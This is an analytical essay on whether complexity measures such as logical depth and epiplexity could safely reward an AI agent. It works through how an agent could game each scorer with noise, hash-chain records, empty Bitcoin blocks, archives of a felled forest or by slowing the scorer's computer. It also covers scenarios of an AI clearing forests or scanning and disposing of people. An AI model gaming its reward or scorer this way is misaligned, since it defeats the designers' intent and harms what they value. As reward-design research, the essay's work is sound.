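Noise gets these low scores only if it changes from image to image. None of the papers above works through the following case, so the analysis is inferred from their definitions.

Suppose an agent fills a square of 100 by 100 tiles at random and copies it 100 times to cover the plot. It then changes each tile's colour with 1 per cent probability. The random square takes 10,000 bits to describe. Recording which tiles changed takes about 0.081 bits per tile, or roughly 80,800 bits for the whole plot. Two models explain the image equally well.

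| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image that repeats some square with about 1% errors | a few hundred | about 90,800 | about 91,000 |
| Every image that repeats this particular square with about 1% errors | a few hundred more than 10,000 | about 80,800 | about 91,000 |

Sophistication uses the smaller model, so the random square counts as an accidental detail and the score is a few hundred bits. A scorer that examines one square at a time can't use that model, because it can't detect that the squares resemble one another. It has to either store the random square or use the full 10,000 bits to encode each copy. Storing the square takes far fewer bits overall, so the scorer counts 10,000 random bits as structure.

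The agent could score higher with a larger square, and would do best by making the entire plot one fixed random pattern. Suppose the scorer is a network that trains on one photograph of the plot per day and can't look back at earlier ones. The first photograph takes about a million bits to encode, but after enough days the network has memorised the tiles and needs almost no bits for each new photograph. By the prequential method, that first photograph alone adds about a million bits to the estimated epiplexity. A forest whose image compresses to 585,000 bits gives the network less to memorise, and its moving leaves are partly unpredictable, so noise is again the agent's best option.

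A designer can prevent this by letting the network see the previous day's photograph. A short rule, "copy yesterday's image", then predicts the random tiles perfectly, so the tiles add almost nothing to the score. But the same rule predicts most of the forest, since the trunks and branches also stay in place. The rest of the score would come from learning how leaves move and how shadows change over the day, which the network could learn equally well from other trees. The score would therefore give the agent little reason to keep that particular forest if it could plant or simulate another with the same general behaviour.

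## Does rewarding long computation keep out fabricated patterns?

Measures such as epiplexity give noise a low score, but an agent can still score well with a pattern that a few lines of code can print. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which measures computing time instead of bits. A pattern that can be computed quickly is never deep, so a designer might hope that an agent rewarded for depth would find it easier to preserve a forest than to fabricate something equally deep.

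### Running time as evidence of a history

In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) treats the programs that print a string x as competing explanations of how x came about. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time indicates how much work probably went into x.

The running time of a single program is an unstable measure, though. If another program were one bit longer and a billion times faster, the definition would ignore it. Bennett therefore adds a significance level s, measured in bits:

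D_s(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s}.

U is a universal computer, T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes, and p* is the shortest program that prints p. The difference |p| − |p*| is the number of bits that compressing p would save. So the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and can't be compressed by s bits or more. Bennett regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts that he considered several other definitions and chose this one partly because it seemed to give a stronger version of the slow growth law, explained below.

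Four familiar ways of filling the test plot are all shallow. The step counts in the table are rough.

| What is on the plot | A program that is hard to compress | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | Prints white a million times | about a million steps |
| Field of noise | Contains the whole image and prints it | about a million steps |
| Half blank, half noise | Contains the random half and prints white for the rest | about a million steps |
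| Pseudorandom output | Expands a 256-bit seed | millions of steps |

Printing a million pixels takes about a million steps whatever they show, so a designer should compare depth with the size of the recording. Ay and colleagues call a string shallow if its depth barely exceeds its length, and they show that nearly all strings are shallow. An agent that lays tiles at random will therefore almost certainly get a low depth score.

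A scorer that can't find the seed of the pseudorandom tiles will mistake them for noise, but this doesn't help the agent because noise is also shallow.

The photograph of the forest is harder to classify as deep or shallow. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett argues that even one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolutionary history. He adds that if pseudorandom choices had replaced every accident in the Earth's history, living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth. However, a camera doesn't record DNA. A graphics program that quickly draws typical trees, together with a long list of accidental details, might be nearly as short as the best description of the photograph, which would make the photograph shallow even though the forest is deep.

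### The slow growth law

A flask of sterile nutrient doesn't turn into a bacterial culture by itself. Bennett points out that the second law of thermodynamics would allow this change, and he attributes its absence instead to the slow growth law. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

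The deterministic half follows from the definition in three steps.

1. Suppose x is shallow. Then some program p prints x in a short time T, and one can't compress p by s bits.
2. Let f be a fast process that turns x into y, with code c bits long. Running p and then f prints y in the time T plus the running time of f.
3. The combined program contains p, so a very short description of it would also give a short description of p. One can therefore compress the combined program by at most about s + c bits.

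So y is also shallow, at a slightly higher significance level. If f tosses coins, the results become part of the program, and by the earlier counting argument they are almost always incompressible. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) proves a version of the law for infinite sequences, more directly than earlier proofs.

In *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) study a simpler measure of depth, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), which is the number of extra bits needed to describe x if the program must finish within t steps. They prove that a fast process can raise this depth only slightly if good pseudorandom generators exist and the time limit for the output is long enough. The result fails if BPP = EXP, meaning that fast programs that use coin tosses could solve every problem that ordinary programs can solve in exponential time. Few computer scientists expect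 this, but nobody has ruled it out.

The law gives some protection. An agent that fells a deep forest loses its depth at once and cannot regain it from shallow material without a long computation. But the law doesn't limit how fast depth can spread from something that already has it. A single bacterium can turn the flask into a culture, and by Bennett's account the organised complexity barely changes as the bacteria multiply, because copying a string hardly affects its depth. For the same reason, an agent could keep much of a forest's depth by storing a few seeds.

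### The ethics of organized complexity

*Algorithmic statistics* quotes Bennett's description of depth as "a formal measure of value". Vidal and Delahaye build an ethics with three imperatives on this idea. They use the simplest definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that the harder an object would be to rebuild, the more value it has.

- *Preserve organized complexity.* This covers endangered species, monuments and backups of data. Sometimes preserving a function is enough, since nobody misses computers built from vacuum tubes.
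- *Augment it.* Because of the slow growth law, this takes time and has to build on earlier work.
- *Recursively promote it.* A mathematician who proves a theorem creates organized complexity, and publishing it in a book helps to preserve it. Founding a library protects many such books, and helping a government that funds libraries goes one level further. A library's alarm system has little depth of its own but is valuable for what it protects.

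Vidal and Delahaye respond to the objection that a murderer, as a complex organism, would deserve protection. They reply that the three imperatives apply together, to society as well as to the individual. Leaving the murderer free endangers other people, but an execution destroys a complex human being, and modern societies try to account for both. They also respond to an objection about a dictatorship and a democracy of equal complexity. They would judge each by the complexity it is likely to preserve and create, and they expect democracies to do better.

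They also accept that people often prefer an airport novel to a Nobel prize-winner's book. But a reader forced to destroy the last copy of one might still save the harder book. They concede that their ethics, strictly applied, would seem to value a genius above an average person. They support equal rights because these seem most compatible with democracy and social efficiency, which is a sensible reason but doesn't follow from the depth of any individual.

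It is also hard to decide where to start counting. A person's history could begin at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. A designer could choose a starting point by measuring depth relative to a stored reference state, written D(u/h).

The imperatives also leave open how to add up depth across different places. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals without choosing among them. The table's last column is an inference about what an agent could do under each goal if it had one deep record and could copy it using few resources.

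| Goal | What the agent maximises | How the agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The depth of everything taken together | Copies add almost nothing, so it must compute new records |
| Additive | The sum of the depths of all places | Put a copy in every place |
| Egalitarian | The depth of the shallowest place | Put a copy in each of the shallowest places |
| Elitist | The depth of the deepest place | Keep computing for one place and neglect the others |
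| Nashian | The product of the depths of all places | Put a copy in every place |

The global goal protects best against copying, but it doesn't stop an agent from making new deep records. Vidal and Delahaye don't include this problem among the objections they answer.

### Recording every millionth state of a hash chain

A hash function scrambles an input of any length into an output of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find the output without doing the computation. In a hash chain, each output becomes the next input:

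seed → h₁ → h₂ → h₃ → …

Suppose an agent clears the test plot and runs a hash chain from a 256-bit seed. It writes every millionth state onto the plot in black and white tiles and discards the rest. The plot has room for 3,906 states of 256 tiles each. Filling it takes about 3.9 billion hash steps, which a processor doing ten million steps a second would finish in six and a half minutes.

On camera, the result looks like noise. A program can print it from just the seed, the code for the hash function and the distance between entries. If the code takes 4,000 bits, the whole program takes about 4,300, and it has to repeat all 3.9 billion steps. A program that contains the image prints it at once, but one could compress that program by more than 995,000 bits, so it doesn't count at any ordinary significance level.

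Some programs lie between these extremes. A program can skip a million steps by storing one entry, at a cost of 256 bits. At a significance level of 20,000 bits, it can store at most 78 of the 3,906 entries and so avoid only 2 per cent of the work. The record therefore has a depth of about 3.8 billion hash steps. (If depth counted elapsed time on many processors working in parallel, 78 evenly spaced entries would reduce it to about 50 million steps, because the processors could start from all of them at once.)

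The gaps between recorded states are essential. If the agent recorded every state, a program could compute each entry from the previous one in a single step, and the whole plot would take only 3,906 steps.

Recording only the final state would also fail, even after a trillion steps. That state has 256 bits, so a program that contains and prints it finishes immediately and is much shorter than one that contains the code for the hash function. Anyone can continue the chain from this state as easily as from the original seed, so nothing in the state shows that the earlier steps took place.

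Recording a final state can work if the state is large. An agent could fill the plot with a cellular automaton and run it from a simple starting pattern. The final image would have a short description that takes a long time to run, while a program that contained the image would be about a million bits long. But the agent has to stop the automaton in time. Bennett notes that if such a system runs for long enough after reaching equilibrium, specifying the number of steps takes about as many bits as printing the state, and the state becomes shallow again.

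On the measure used by Antunes and colleagues, the hash record scores well above a photograph of the forest. Suppose the time limit is long enough to decompress a photograph but too short to compute one recorded entry from the previous one. If the hash function has no weakness, a program that produces the record within the limit has to store nearly all of its million bits, so the record's depth is about 995,000 bits. The photograph compresses to 585,000 bits, so its depth is at most 585,000 bits.

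Nobody knows whether a forest or the agent's record is deeper on Bennett's measure. A forest might be far deeper than anything the agent could compute in six minutes. But the agent can make its record a thousand times deeper by recording only every billionth state, and the plot will still look the same to a camera. This doesn't violate the slow growth law, because the agent carries out the computation.

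The example works only if there is no shortcut through the chain. May (1994), in *Logical Depth*, made the same qualification in a message to a cryptography mailing list. He explained that hashing a phrase adds no entropy, because the hash function is deterministic, but does add logical depth that an attacker has to deal with. He said only that the attacker "probably" has to repeat the computation, because someone might know a trick for avoiding it.

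Bennett also described a method that needs no such assumption. It makes an n-bit string of depth T by running every program shorter than n bits for T steps, then printing the first n-bit string that none of them has printed. Any program that prints this string within T steps is at least n bits long, although n and T are enough to describe the string. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives the significance level as n − K(T), minus a term that grows with log n. But each extra bit of n doubles the number of programs to run, so this method is far too slow for an agent. With a hash chain, an agent gets about as much depth as the computing it does.

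### The Bitcoin blockchain

Vidal and Delahaye themselves give the Bitcoin blockchain as an example of manufactured depth. They say it has great logical depth, which makes it almost impossible to falsify in practice, and they present this example as a link between depth and intrinsic value.

The blockchain is a public list of payments, divided into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the one before it. To add a block, a computer called a miner must find a number that, together with the rest of the block, produces a hash below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another.

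A program can print the blockchain quickly if it contains the payments and all the winning numbers. It becomes shorter if it leaves out the winning numbers, but it then has to search for them again. If a search takes about 2ᵈ tries, leaving out the solution saves about d bits, because the target rules out all but one in 2ᵈ of the possible numbers. (If the miner started from an arbitrary place, the program also has to store that place, but it still saves about d bits.)

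Suppose a blockchain has 100,000 blocks and each solution took about 2⁷⁰ tries. Leaving out all the solutions saves 7 million bits (less than a megabyte) but adds about 10²⁶ tries to the running time, so the depth depends heavily on the significance level.

| Significance level | Solutions a program may store | Search it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 14 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 million bits | about 14,300 | about 86% |
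| 10 million bits | all 100,000 | none |

The blockchain is enormously deep at the first two levels, but at the third it is no deeper than its payments, because the search adds no depth.

The searches are useful to people who rely on the payments, because a forger would have to repeat them. But an agent rewarded for depth could mine blocks that contain no payments. Each empty block would take as many tries and add as much depth as a full one. The solutions are also easy to check, since one hash per block confirms that a number meets the target. If a designer gave the scorer a special test for this kind of work, empty blocks would become a more reliable source of reward.

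### Cost and value

Szabo argued in the 1990s that depth measures cost. He compares the California condor with the cow. Evolution selected both animals' genes over a very long time, and he thinks the cow's might even be slightly deeper because people have bred cattle deliberately. The last condor would be much harder to replace than one cow among a billion, but the cow is more useful to anyone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo writes that calling something valuable just because it is expensive is a mistake similar to Karl Marx's labour theory of value.

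Szabo does see a connection between depth and value. A part that evolution or an engineer has refined for one purpose is more likely than an arbitrary part to be useful for another, so deep things tend to be valuable. He thinks depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does. But this tendency comes from processes that select for function. Computing a hash chain involves no such selection, and the resulting record has no other use.

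Vidal and Delahaye make a very similar criticism of measures based on energy, pointing out that an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but isn't particularly complex. By the same reasoning, a record can take a lot of computation to produce and still be worthless. They come close to accepting this when they value scientific theories that took great effort but add that they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". The mathematical definition has no such condition, and to add it, a designer would have to say which computations are worthwhile.

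Deep things can be hard to replace, which is still a good reason for caution. If people lose a species, they may never get it back, and may not know beforehand what it would have been worth to them. This justifies leaving existing deep things alone until someone understands them better, but not filling the world with new things just because they take a lot of computation to make. An agent rewarded for total depth would still gain from making them.

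### Why no program can compute depth

A lecture on Complexity Explorer, an online course site, explains that to find an object's depth, one must first find its shortest programs and then their shortest running times. The first step is impossible in general, because no program can compute K, the length of an object's shortest program.

According to Bennett, one can prove that a deep object is deep, though it takes exponential effort. A program that finishes in fewer than d steps can read fewer than d bits of code, so there are finitely many such programs to run. For each one that prints the object, a search will eventually find a version at least s bits shorter, if one exists. But there is no general way to prove that an object is shallow, because that requires a proof that a fast program that prints it can't be compressed.

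Vidal and Delahaye accept that depth is not computable but hope for useful approximations, like those for Kolmogorov complexity. They cite early attempts, including a 2012 paper by Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel on classifying images. One practical approach is to compress a file and then time its decompression. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and the decompression time for that program's running time.

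This method measures how long one particular decompressor takes, which can have little to do with how the object arose. When gzip compresses the hash record, it finds no repetition and stores the 125,000 bytes as they are. The decompressor then copies them out in a fraction of a second without running the hash function, so the record scores the same as noise. The agent gets no reward for the hash chain, but only because gzip can't detect any long computation. The estimate also leaves out the evolution behind the forest, because gzip restores a photograph without simulating that history.

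An agent could still exploit the timing. Gzip decompression probably takes the most work when a file consists of many short copies from different places, so an agent would look for patterns that produce such files. Choosing a stronger compressor might not help. A compressor based on a neural network typically runs the network once for every symbol it restores, whether the image shows a forest or a blank field, so its decompression time depends mainly on the size of the image. If the designer measures time in seconds instead of counting operations, the agent could also raise its score by slowing the scorer's computer with other work.

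## When would an agent replace natural structures with manufactured ones?

An agent can get a high score from every measure discussed so far by making something worthless, such as static, Rule 54 tiles or a record of hashes. Even if researchers found a measure that scored only genuine structure, the kind that forests, cities and well-made machines have, an agent could still earn more by cutting down a forest and using the land for something that scored higher.

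### A model with 100 hectares

Suppose an agent controls 100 hectares of forest, and each hectare scores 10 points. The agent can clear any part of the forest and build intricate machinery there, which scores 14 points a hectare after subtracting the cost of conversion. If the agent keeps f hectares of forest and the reward is a simple total, it receives

10f + 14(100 − f) = 1,400 − 4f.

Replacing a hectare of forest with machinery raises its score from 10 points to 14, so the agent clears all 100 hectares and earns 1,400 points instead of 1,000. It would do the same if the machinery scored 10.01 points per hectare. It doesn't stop partway, because the last hectare of forest adds no more to the reward than the first.

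A designer might therefore make each kind of structure count for less as the agent accumulates more of it, for example by using square roots:

10√f + 14√(100 − f).

One more hectare of forest now adds about 5/√f points, and one more hectare of machinery adds about 7/√(100 − f). The agent does best when the two are equal, which happens when (100 − f)/f = 49/25, or f is about 33.8. It keeps about 34 hectares of forest and scores 172 points, compared with 100 for leaving the forest alone and 140 for clearing it all.

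If the machinery scores b instead of 14, the agent keeps 10,000/(100 + b²) hectares.

| Machinery's score, b | Forest kept under the simple total | Forest kept with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 ha | 80 ha |
| 10 | any amount (a tie) | 50 ha |
| 14 | 0 | 34 ha |
| 20 | 0 | 20 ha |
| 100 | 0 | 1 ha |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 ha (about 100 square metres) |

With square roots, the agent always clears some of the forest and keeps the rest. Even if the machinery scores only half as well as the forest, the agent clears 20 hectares, because the first hectare of machinery adds far more than the last hectare of forest. As the agent gets better at building, the forest it keeps shrinks roughly with the square of the machinery's score.

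### Conditions that would protect the forest

Under the simple total, the forest is safe only if nothing the agent can build scores more than 10 points a hectare after deductions. A large deduction for conversion may only delay the felling. Suppose the agent loses 100 points once for converting a hectare, which then scores 14 points a year instead of 10. The agent recovers the loss after 25 years, so it leaves the forest alone if it plans ten years ahead and clears it if it plans fifty years ahead.

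Under the square-root rule, an agent that also has at least 196 hectares of bare land does best to put all its machinery there and keep the whole forest. Once machinery covers 196 hectares, another hectare of it adds no more than the hundredth hectare of forest does. But the bare land needed is b² hectares, so machinery that scores 100 would require 10,000 hectares.

The square-root rule also works only if the scorer can tell different kinds of structure apart. If the designer takes the square root of the total instead, the agent clears everything, because whatever raises the total also raises its square root. Measuring the joint complexity of the whole valley might distinguish the kinds without a list of them, since a hectare that closely resembles its neighbour adds little new information.

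That gives the agent a reason to invent new kinds of machinery. If it can build ten equally good kinds, each adding its own square root to the score, it keeps less than 5 of the 100 hectares of forest. With a hundred kinds, it keeps about half a hectare. The bare land needed to protect the whole forest grows in proportion to the number of kinds. For a million kinds, it is 196 million hectares, roughly the area of Mexico. The forest would keep a larger share if the scorer also counted its species as separate kinds.

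A designer could instead subtract points for every hectare of forest lost. Under the simple total, any penalty above 4 points a hectare is enough. But the designer then has to specify the forest in the reward, either by name or through a stored reference state.

### Features that the reward leaves out

The agent clears the forest because the score leaves out something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a gain in one eventually requires a loss in another. The agent's reward function is fixed and depends on only some of the attributes.

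Suppose the designer values both the forest and the machinery, with a true utility of 30√f + 14√(100 − f), where f is the number of hectares of forest remaining, but rewards the agent only for machinery. As the agent clears the forest, the utility first rises from 300 to about 331 when 82 hectares remain, since some machinery is worth having. An inspector who visited during this stage would conclude that the reward was working well. The utility then falls, dropping below 300 when about 41 hectares remain and reaching 140 when the forest is gone.

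If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. The stronger theorem says that utility eventually falls below any level you care to name, under two further conditions:

- If the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and cost, and the cost of increasing an attribute never becomes negligible.
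- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The second condition explains why the loss in the example stops at 140. A forest cannot have less than zero hectares, and the designer's utility is still finite at zero. If the forest contributed 30 ln f instead of 30√f, the loss would grow without limit as f approached zero.

The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) was mostly positive but included concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. For a complexity reward, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent can always give up some of an attribute the reward omits to gain more of one it includes. This assumption would fail if only living things could score highly, because the agent could not raise the score by sacrificing them.

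Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. First, if the agent can hold constant every attribute that the reward omits, a suitable reward on the others is safe, but the designer would need a way to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Second, people could keep revising the reward as the world changes. This works for small steps if the agent doesn't waste resources and the reward always covers whatever matters most at the time. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from revising the reward.

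Cohen and colleagues cite the theorem when they argue that, in many settings, preventing an agent from getting nearly the maximum reward is a bare minimum for safety.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a reward must specify about people's wishes to be safe. They compare two agents. One knows nothing about the world or what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other understands the world completely but pursues a goal unrelated to people's wishes. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, so the second agent does far more harm. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two agents' results.

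Under these conditions, Marklund and colleagues show that a fixed reward for outcomes is safe to give a very capable agent only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. A formula for complexity that fits on a page can contain at most a few tens of thousands of bits, and most of them concern compression or computing time rather than people. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix a particular failure once someone has found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also find that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

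### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Musk's argument for a curious AI is the best-known claim that an optimiser would keep what already exists. When he introduced his company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is far more interesting than Mars.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom does the flies any good. Several of his objections are about replacement:

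- A curious AI would eventually learn what it wanted to know about human flourishing and move on to something else.
- Leaving society intact may be an inefficient way to study people. The AI could scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, perhaps crude ones.
- After a thousand years of people, intelligent lizards might be more interesting.
- The AI might not share our interests. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about us, it might grow fingers in vats.

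He also points out that random noise is more complex than people by some definitions, and doubts that current training could reliably instil any particular goal. He would prefer an AI that follows orders, because someone could then tell it to stop.

Musk developed the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that for the universe to be understood, intelligence must survive and grow in scale and "scope", by which he meant different types of intelligence. He added that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free resources for only a very small number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

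If the AI has a whole galaxy to build in and its robots are all alike, the resources that people use add almost nothing to its reward. This argument is much better than the comparison with Mars, and it closely resembles the square-root model with plenty of bare land.

But the robots don't have to be alike. Musk himself wants a greater variety of intelligence, and Patel suggested that an AI could make a million kinds of robot, although in his scenario humans also stay on Earth. An AI that starts on Earth might also need fewer resources to clear a city than to reach another star. And it could avoid losing information by scanning people first, as Alexander suggests. Even if Musk is right, the AI might keep only a small reserve for humans. When Patel pointed out that people are not expanding the range of chimpanzees, Musk replied that we have made protected zones for them.

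Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also discuss Musk's plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths. This shows why an AI's interest in people may not be enough to keep them safe. It doesn't prove that an AI would get rid of people, since a large enough AI might tolerate some inefficiency.

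Musk told Patel that his predictions were "only probabilities" and that he doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He repeated the point about control in a speech to the staff of Cursor, a coding company he had recently bought, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* (2026). Musk said SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) needed to develop technology that could control AI automatically, and to do so before its rivals. He had earlier argued that a curious AI would choose to spare people, so his call for automatic control suggests that he doesn't rely on curiosity alone.

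### The cost of matching a forest

The strongest argument for a complexity reward is that the agent may be unable to build anything that scores higher than a forest. A forest grows, repairs itself and runs on sunlight, while machinery needs parts and power. A forest also has structure at every scale, from the canopy down to the molecules in each cell. If a measure counted all of this, building and maintaining machinery might take so many resources that its net score stayed below 10. Fabricating something as deep as a forest, in Bennett's sense, might also take an enormous amount of computing.

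An agent that isn't sure how complex the forest is has another reason to wait. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that further study will reveal structure worth 60 points a hectare each year instead of 10. If it had to choose today, it would clear the forest, because the forest's expected score is only 10.5. But a year of study loses it 4 points a hectare, and if it finds the extra structure, it gains 46 points a hectare every year afterwards. The expected gain is 0.46 points a hectare each year, which makes up for the loss in about nine years. An agent that cares about the distant future should therefore study the forest before felling it.

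These are good reasons to expect an agent with modest abilities to leave a forest alone, but they weaken as the agent improves. It may need fewer resources to build while the forest's score stays much the same, and it will no longer be uncertain about the forest once it has studied it thoroughly.

The agent also only has to match the forest's score, not the forest itself. If the score is computed from photographs, structure inside the cells doesn't affect it. If the score rewards depth, a long enough hash chain might match the forest's score.

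### Robots rewarded for regularity

No experiment has tested whether an agent would replace a natural structure such as a forest. Some evidence comes from simulated robots that arrange loose objects, although they were rewarded for regularity rather than complexity. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) wanted robots to practise building things instead of throwing blocks around, as curious agents often do.

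Their reward uses the horizontal distance between each pair of objects along two axes, rounded to a grid. It is the negative entropy of the list of these distances, so repeated distances score higher than varied ones. The table shows the calculation for three blocks.

| Arrangement | Distances between pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | three different ones | −1.58 bits |
| Evenly spaced line | one repeated, one different | −0.92 bits |
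| Stack | all zero | 0 |

When the planning program could test its moves in the simulator itself, a robot arm given six blocks built lines and other regular patterns, and sometimes a stack of all six, the best possible arrangement. With no other reward, the arm might lay the blocks in a line and not touch them again for the rest of the session. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that the robot has no incentive to destroy a pattern unless it can find a more regular one within its planning horizon.

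The line therefore survived because the robot didn't plan far enough ahead to find a way to build something better. A robot that did would have a reason to take the line apart and stack the blocks. In practice, robots that planned with their own learned models kept changing their patterns because the models' predictions were imperfect. An agent that overestimated what it could build might likewise fell a forest and gain nothing.

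The researchers also placed a three-block pyramid outside the arm's reach and gave the arm loose blocks. The arm built a matching pyramid in 73 per cent of 15 attempts. Copying increased the reward because repetition makes the whole scene more regular. This doesn't show that the arm would preserve an existing structure, because it couldn't touch the original. If it had been able to, it would have scored higher by putting all six blocks into one stack. A similar reward would probably favour a plantation of identical trees in rows over a wild forest.

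### Habitat area under England's biodiversity metric

England has a policy of scoring habitats and letting people exchange one for another. Most new developments must achieve a biodiversity net gain of at least 10 per cent, which developers calculate from the area, type and condition of the habitats before and after building.

CIEEM's *New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* summarises a 2021 study by zu Ermgassen and colleagues of planning applications in six local authorities that adopted biodiversity net gain early. The area of non-urban habitat fell by 34 per cent across the developments. Most were on cropland and pasture with low biodiversity value, and developers generally promised smaller areas of better habitat in return.

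The arithmetic resembles the 100-hectare model. A site of 100 hectares that scores 10 points a hectare has 1,000 points and needs 1,100, a 10% gain. The developer can use 34 hectares for something else and still report that gain if the remaining 66 score about 16.7 points each.

The gains in the study were also predictions. The project, whose early results Wildlife and Countryside Link (2020) published, compared each site's existing habitats with those developers predicted after construction. Environmental News Network's *Mandatory biodiversity net gain may not deliver the desired outcomes for nature* adds that the better habitats developers promised would come years after the original ones were lost.

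Later evidence suggests that the metric's flexibility affects where developers create habitat. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Building for nature* cites research showing that, by June 2025, landowners had sold less than 2 per cent of the land registered for offsetting damage elsewhere. One likely reason is that many developers can reach 10 per cent on their own sites, partly because the metric lets them replace larger, low-scoring habitats with smaller, high-scoring ones.

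We can learn only a little about an AI agent from a human policy. Developers want to build houses, so they treat the score as a requirement to meet rather than a reward to maximise. Some of the exchanges may also be good for wildlife, since a small wood can support more species than a large wheat field. And the metric's designers specified which habitats they value, whereas a complexity reward is supposed to make that unnecessary.

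An agent that earns points for strawberries as well as complexity would reach the required complexity score using only part of the land and farm the rest. If it were rewarded only for complexity, it would fill the rest with more high-scoring structure instead.

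## Does tying the reward to a reference state of the world prevent this?

A complexity reward gives an agent no reason to prefer an old forest to new machinery that scores higher. A designer can try to fix this by storing a description of the world, or of humanity, at a chosen time and making the reward depend on how the later state u relates to this reference state, h. There are three obvious ways to score that relation using information theory, but an agent can earn nearly the full reward under each of them without keeping any trees alive.

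Let h be today's photograph of the forest on the test plot, and suppose K(h) is 585,000 bits, the size of the compressed image.

### Rewarding whatever is new

The conditional complexity K(u|h) is the length of the shortest program that prints u given h as input. If tomorrow's photograph is identical to today's, the program only has to copy its input, which takes a few dozen bits. If the wind has flipped 2 per cent of the pixels at random, the program also has to list the changes, which takes about 141,000 bits.

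An agent rewarded for K(u|h) does best by covering the plot with noise. The counting argument still applies because each program prints at most one string when h is fixed, so almost every image has a K(u|h) close to a million bits. Adding the reference state also strengthens the incentive to cut down the forest, since leaving it standing earns the agent 585,000 bits under plain K but almost nothing under K(u|h) on a still day.

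A designer could subtract K(u|h) from the reward instead of adding it. The penalty would then be a million bits for noise and 141,000 for the windblown forest, but only a few dozen for a blank field, because a short program can print a blank field without using h.

### Rewarding whatever can be recovered

The mutual information between h and u is

K(h) − K(h|u),

the number of bits that u saves someone who wants to reconstruct h. A blank field saves nothing, and neither does noise that has no connection with h. Rule 54 tiles and hash records also score about zero. The most an agent can earn is K(h), when u contains everything needed to restore the photograph. For the first time, all the usual fabrications score close to nothing.

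However, the agent can still earn the full reward by destroying the forest and keeping an archive of it. The agent photographs the forest, compresses the picture to 585,000 bits and cuts down the trees. It then lays out the compressed file in black and white tiles over 58.5 per cent of the plot, with the decompressor's code beside it. Running that code on the tiles reproduces h exactly, so K(h|u) is a few dozen bits. If the recording u also covers the agent's hard disk, the agent can store the 73-kilobyte file there instead of laying tiles.

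The archive even outscores the living forest. After the wind has flipped 2 per cent of the pixels, restoring the old photograph from the new one may take up to 141,000 bits, which could lower the forest's score to about 444,000, while the archive's score stays at 585,000. Growth, seasons and fallen branches widen the gap every year.

A more detailed h wouldn't help. The designer has to store h somewhere to compute the reward, so a storage device of about the same size can always hold a copy. If the designer forgets to exclude the scorer's own memory from u, the reward reaches its maximum before the agent acts.

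No program can compute the exact mutual information, and compressors estimate it poorly. A natural estimate is the compressed size of h plus that of u, minus the size of both compressed together. With gzip, even an untouched forest would score about zero, because the matching pixels lie far outside gzip's window. A compressor with a larger window finds exact copies, but the bytes no longer match if the camera shifts sideways by one pixel, so the agent's best option would again be an exact copy.

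### From a ratio to a difference

The 2014 LessWrong proposal rewards logical depth instead of bits. Its author wanted a deep, evolving future but saw that an optimiser rewarded for depth alone might chop people up to build better computers. The author also wanted it to be *our* future, so the reward needed a term that refers to present humanity.

That term is relative logical depth, D(u/h), the running time of the fastest program that prints u with h as input, counting only programs that are incompressible even given h. If h is a useful starting point for computing u, D(u/h) is much smaller than D(u).

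The author's first formula, the ratio D(u/h)/D(u), was meant to penalize computation that makes no use of human history. The penalty was severe enough that the author worried about "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life". After commenters questioned the formula, the author changed it to (D(h) + D(u/h))/D(u), then admitted that this was wrong too and suggested D(u) − D(u/h).

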